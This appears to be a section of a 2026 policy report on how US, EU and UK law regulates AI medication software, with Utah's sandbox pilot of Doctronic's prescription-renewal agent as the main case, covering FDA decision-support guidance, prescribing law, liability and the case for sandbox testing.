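Whether a tool meets the condition on inputs can depend on how often a measurement is taken. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information and a sensor's repeated readings as a pattern, but accepts that there is a continuum between them. A tool that helps a doctor adjust insulin could therefore meet the condition if it uses a few fasting readings, but not if it uses the full sensor trace.

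To allow independent review, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which data the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and which of the patient's data are missing or unexpected. Developers may meet the independent-review condition in other ways.

If software fails a condition, its maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The most common route is 510(k) clearance, which requires evidence that the product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market.

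### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January and made a minor correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer the clinician a list of options to qualify for the exemption. The biggest change is that the FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

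Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives a specific treatment directive still fails the clinician-as-user condition for exemption from the definition of a device. The FDA has only announced that it won't enforce the rules in these cases, a policy it could reverse without any change in the law. The law firm Cooley goes further than the guidance in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), treating such software as exempt. Another law firm, Covington, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA hasn't defined when a single option is "clinically appropriate".

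The FDA also moved its exclusion of urgent decisions to the independent-review condition, reasoning that automation bias increases when clinicians have no time to consider other information. Cooley notes that the FDA's only citation for this is a 2004 conference paper on automation. Later experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to emergencies. The medical students tested by Lyell and colleagues had a drug reference at hand but still missed most of the dangerous prescriptions when the software's alerts were wrong. The condition requires that clinicians be able to check a recommendation, which is weak protection if they usually don't check.

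The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might describe. According to Covington, it doesn't address how the FDA will regulate newer products such as medical chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals.

### Applying the test to four products

| Product | Likely status | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction checker for pharmacists | Not a device | The pharmacist can check each warning against an accepted source |
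| Model that recommends one dose to a doctor | Depends on the case | Whether only one dose is appropriate |
| Insulin titration app for patients | Device | The user is a patient |
| Agent that renews prescriptions without prior review | Probably a device | No clinician makes the decision |

The interaction checker is the easiest case because the FDA counts pharmacists as health professionals and lists interaction and allergy warnings among its examples of exempt software. The warnings must come from current drug labelling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. A language model that wrote warnings from its training data alone could lose the exemption, because a pharmacist couldn't trace a warning to its source. The FDA's examples also include notifications that support medication reconciliation, so a tool that shows a clinician the differences between two medication lists is probably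 exempt too.

The answer for the dose model can depend on the drug. If the 76-year-old woman takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation and has at most one of the risk factors that call for a lower dose, the standard dose is the only appropriate one. A model that recommended that dose to her doctor and showed the dosing criteria would probably benefit from the new policy. But her doctor might reasonably restart methotrexate at any of several doses, so a model that returned only "15 mg weekly" would be a device. This is an inference, because the FDA's closest example is about choosing an antibiotic rather than a dose.

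The policy also depends on someone correctly judging that there is only one good option. Overconfidence was the most common failure in the NHS medication reviews, so developers shouldn't leave that judgment to the model.

The titration app is a device because software that gives recommendations to patients or carers doesn't qualify for the exemption. One of the FDA's examples, an app that calculates mealtime insulin doses, doesn't qualify for this reason and because the decision is urgent. Changing a long-acting dose every three days is less urgent, but the patient is still the user.

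The renewal agent's regulatory status depends on whether a doctor reviews every renewal. While one does, the developer could argue that the agent only makes recommendations to a clinician. That argument is much weaker once the agent sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, because the pharmacist, though a health professional, receives a prescription to fill rather than a recommendation to consider.

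Doctronic's proposal makes the exemption harder to claim. It describes refills as "repetitive administrative tasks", which would help because the law separately exempts some administrative software. But it also describes the system as performing "the prescription renewal function currently performed by physicians", which fits the eight-part medical interview much better.

### Insulin software as a precedent

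For about a decade, the FDA has cleared software that sets doses for patients. In 2016 it cleared Insulia, an app that adjusts long-acting insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes under a plan from their clinician. UpDoc, cleared in 2026, adds a language model that talks to the patient, but a separate component calculates the dose.

These clearances are a good precedent for software that applies a clinician's formula within set limits, but a poor one for a language model that chooses the dose itself, because the FDA could check UpDoc's calculations exhaustively and cannot do the same for open-ended advice. The FDA also did not require a clinical study of UpDoc's product.

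A renewal agent has a simpler output than an insulin app, since it can only approve an existing dose or escalate. But its decision depends on an interview about the patient's whole health, and no one has written a complete formula for that decision. A developer could follow the insulin precedent more closely by having the prescriber authorise renewals in advance, with conditions such as a normal kidney test in the past six months. Software could then check those conditions, and the language model would only collect the answers.

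### What the FDA has done about Utah

Utah cannot waive federal device law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed agreement with Doctronic leaves the company subject to all federal law and responsible for obtaining any federal permits. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

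An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press in July that the agency hadn't authorised any AI chatbots. That seems to conflict with UpDoc's announcement a month earlier, unless the FDA regards UpDoc as dosing software with a conversational interface. The spokesperson didn't say whether Doctronic needs authorisation, and the AP described the agency's approach as hands-off.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that says the system should probably be a device, and that nothing will happen unless the FDA acts. Public Citizen has asked Utah to suspend its renewal pilots while their legality and safety are reviewed.

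The FDA's main step since then has been a discussion paper on generative AI, released on 18 August (FDA, 2026). According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), the paper proposes to judge risk on two scales, the device's autonomy and the clinical significance of its output. Drafting a statin renewal for a doctor would presumably rank low on both, while renewing apixaban without review would rank high. These scales are more useful for agents than the four conditions, which only determine whether a product is exempt.

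The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train. A product would first undergo benchmark tests, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. After release, manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying language model as well as their own product, which would address the problem of a model changing after approval.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so none of this is policy yet. The FDA's paper asks 26 questions, some of them about agents, and had attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports the two scales but wants the FDA to keep exempt software out of the framework (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Law360's *FDA 'Competency'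 Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. A competence test resembles the exams doctors take to get a license, and licensing doctors is a state responsibility.

### Who may prescribe

Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" for most of the drugs in this report, and leaves licensing to the states. Utah hasn't licensed Doctronic's AI, but the state's licensing division has promised not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement and only renews prescriptions.

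The promise also covers doctors who work for Doctronic, whose names can appear on renewals. The division won't discipline a doctor for unlawful or unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber, but only if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A patient may therefore see a doctor's name on a prescription that no doctor has considered.

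A sandbox waiver is temporary. The Office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the profession, and either the Office or the company can end the arrangement at any time. The contract, signed in October 2025, allows one extension of up to 12 months. Utah will need a new agreement or a change in the law for the service to continue beyond October 2027.

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to the Associated Press. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) says that disputes like the one between Utah's medical board and its AI office could arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have their own sandboxes.

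The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a federal bill, would allow an AI system to count as a practitioner who may prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Schweikert's similar bill from 2023 lapsed when the previous Congress ended.

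The bill would be stricter than the sandbox used for the Utah pilot, because Doctronic would need a decision from the FDA and not just a state waiver. It would not settle what evidence the FDA should demand or who would be liable for a mistake.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union regulates more medication software than the United States does. In a 2017 case brought by the French industry group Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it doesn't act on the body. A patient-specific interaction checker can therefore be a medical device in the EU but exempt from device regulation in the United States.

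Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sets the risk class of medical device software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software for insulin or anticoagulant dosing could fall into either higher class. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale.

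The EU's AI Act treats AI in these products as high-risk. Its duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028. A month later, it separately proposed relaxing Rule 11 and removing most medical devices from the direct scope of the high-risk duties. European regulation could therefore become considerably lighter than the original texts suggest.

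In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats decision-support software as a medical device if it applies automated reasoning, such as dose calculation. But the rules in Great Britain derive from older EU law, under which much software falls into the lowest risk class and manufacturers can assess it themselves. The MHRA plans to move some of this software into higher classes.

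The MHRA also runs a sandbox, the AI Airlock, which it launched in 2024. Companies use it to work with the regulator on difficult questions, such as how to test for invented statements or monitor a product after release. Taking part doesn't amount to approval, and unlike Utah's programme, the Airlock doesn't allow software to prescribe. Both the EU and the UK reserve prescribing for qualified professionals, so a service like Doctronic's would need a change in prescribing law as well as device approval.

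### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a doctor renews a prescription wrongly, the patient knows who is responsible. The doctor is licensed, a board can discipline her, and her insurer can pay. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2026; summarised by Nonalgorithmic) argues that automated renewal spreads this responsibility over five parties.

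Suppose Doctronic has reached the phase without prior review and renews the woman's apixaban. She didn't mention taking ibuprofen, and she has a serious bleed.

| Party | Possible responsibility | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Its interview failed to discover the ibuprofen | Its terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration |
| A doctor working for Doctronic | The doctor approved earlier renewals, which helped the system reach this phase | The doctor never saw her case |
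| The state | It allowed the service to operate | By statute, it isn't responsible for such claims |
| The pharmacy | It supplied apixaban without asking about painkillers | The ibuprofen wasn't in its records |
| The patient | She accepted the terms and left out the ibuprofen | She may not have known that it mattered |

Jaiswal and colleagues also report that, according to the terms, the service does not create a doctor–patient relationship, which is normally the basis of a malpractice claim. Doctronic is exempt from having to give patients a medical record, which could make it harder to prove what the AI asked. The company has to log the system's decisions, but a patient might need a court or an arbitrator to order it to release the logs.

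The agreement with Utah is more protective than this account suggests. It makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service and preserves every legal remedy for users and third parties, so the state has waived only its own power to enforce certain licensing rules. Of the five parties, Utah clearly expects Doctronic to pay. The company must cover any claims against the Office and the licensing division that arise from the pilot, and Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* frees the state from responsibility for those claims.

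Doctronic also has malpractice insurance, according to Nonalgorithmic. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that this cover for AI decisions may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. Without insurance, a young company might be unable to pay compensation for a severe injury. However, the signed agreement requires only adequate "financial resources" and doesn't mention malpractice insurance, so it sets no minimum cover.

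Jaiswal and colleagues are right that compensation could be hard to obtain, but the main obstacle is Doctronic's terms, not the number of parties. Patients often sue a doctor, a hospital and a manufacturer together, and courts can divide the blame. Compulsory arbitration and a cap on damages would weaken a claim even if Doctronic were the only defendant. Utah could fix much of this by requiring companies, in future agreements, to offer fair terms, carry a minimum level of insurance and give patients access to their own logs.

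FDA clearance would not necessarily protect the company from lawsuits. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), patients can generally still bring state-law claims over devices with 510(k) clearance. The Court later blocked many such claims over devices approved through the FDA's much stricter premarket approval process.

European patients may soon find it easier to get compensation under a new Product Liability Directive that covers software, including AI. EU countries must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products placed on the market after that date. An injured patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, only that a defect in the product caused the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes it too difficult to prove one and the patient has shown that a defect is likely.

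### Testing in a sandbox before device review

The best argument for Utah's approach is that some evidence can come only from real use. Simulated patients can't show how often real patients forget to mention a painkiller, or whether they take their tablets more regularly. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a favourable assessment in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the medical board (2026) describes each agreement as a controlled test of one way of delivering a regulated service.

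Device review also has weaknesses. UpDoc's clearance shows that a product can pass without a clinical study, so a well-run pilot could produce better evidence about patients than the FDA would have required. Device law may also fit general-purpose AI poorly. An article from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the law suits products with a finite set of measurable tasks, whereas one generative model can interpret tests, dose medicines and counsel patients.

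That article nevertheless opposes Utah's route, and the objections to it are serious. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the same university, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before the launch. Patients in the pilot pay for a service instead of enrolling in a study, which would normally have an independent ethics committee and a plan for comparing results. A company can also start in the state with the least demanding tests if each state sets its own.

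Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that leadership from the FDA matters most because the alternative is a patchwork of rules. UpDoc already has clearance, so it would benefit if competitors needed it too. But his concern is reasonable, since a patient's protection from a wrong dose of apixaban shouldn't depend on which state she lives in.

Federal law already offers a compromise, the investigational device exemption, which lets a company test an uncleared device on patients who have given informed consent. The company needs approval from an ethics committee and, if the risk is significant, from the FDA. Utah could have run much the same pilot under one, though probably with a later start and higher costs.

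The case for operating without involving the FDA is strongest while a doctor approves each renewal, and much weaker when renewals go directly to the pharmacy. Before Utah allows direct renewals for medicines such as apixaban, it should require Doctronic to obtain either FDA authorisation or a written decision from the agency that the system isn't a medical device.
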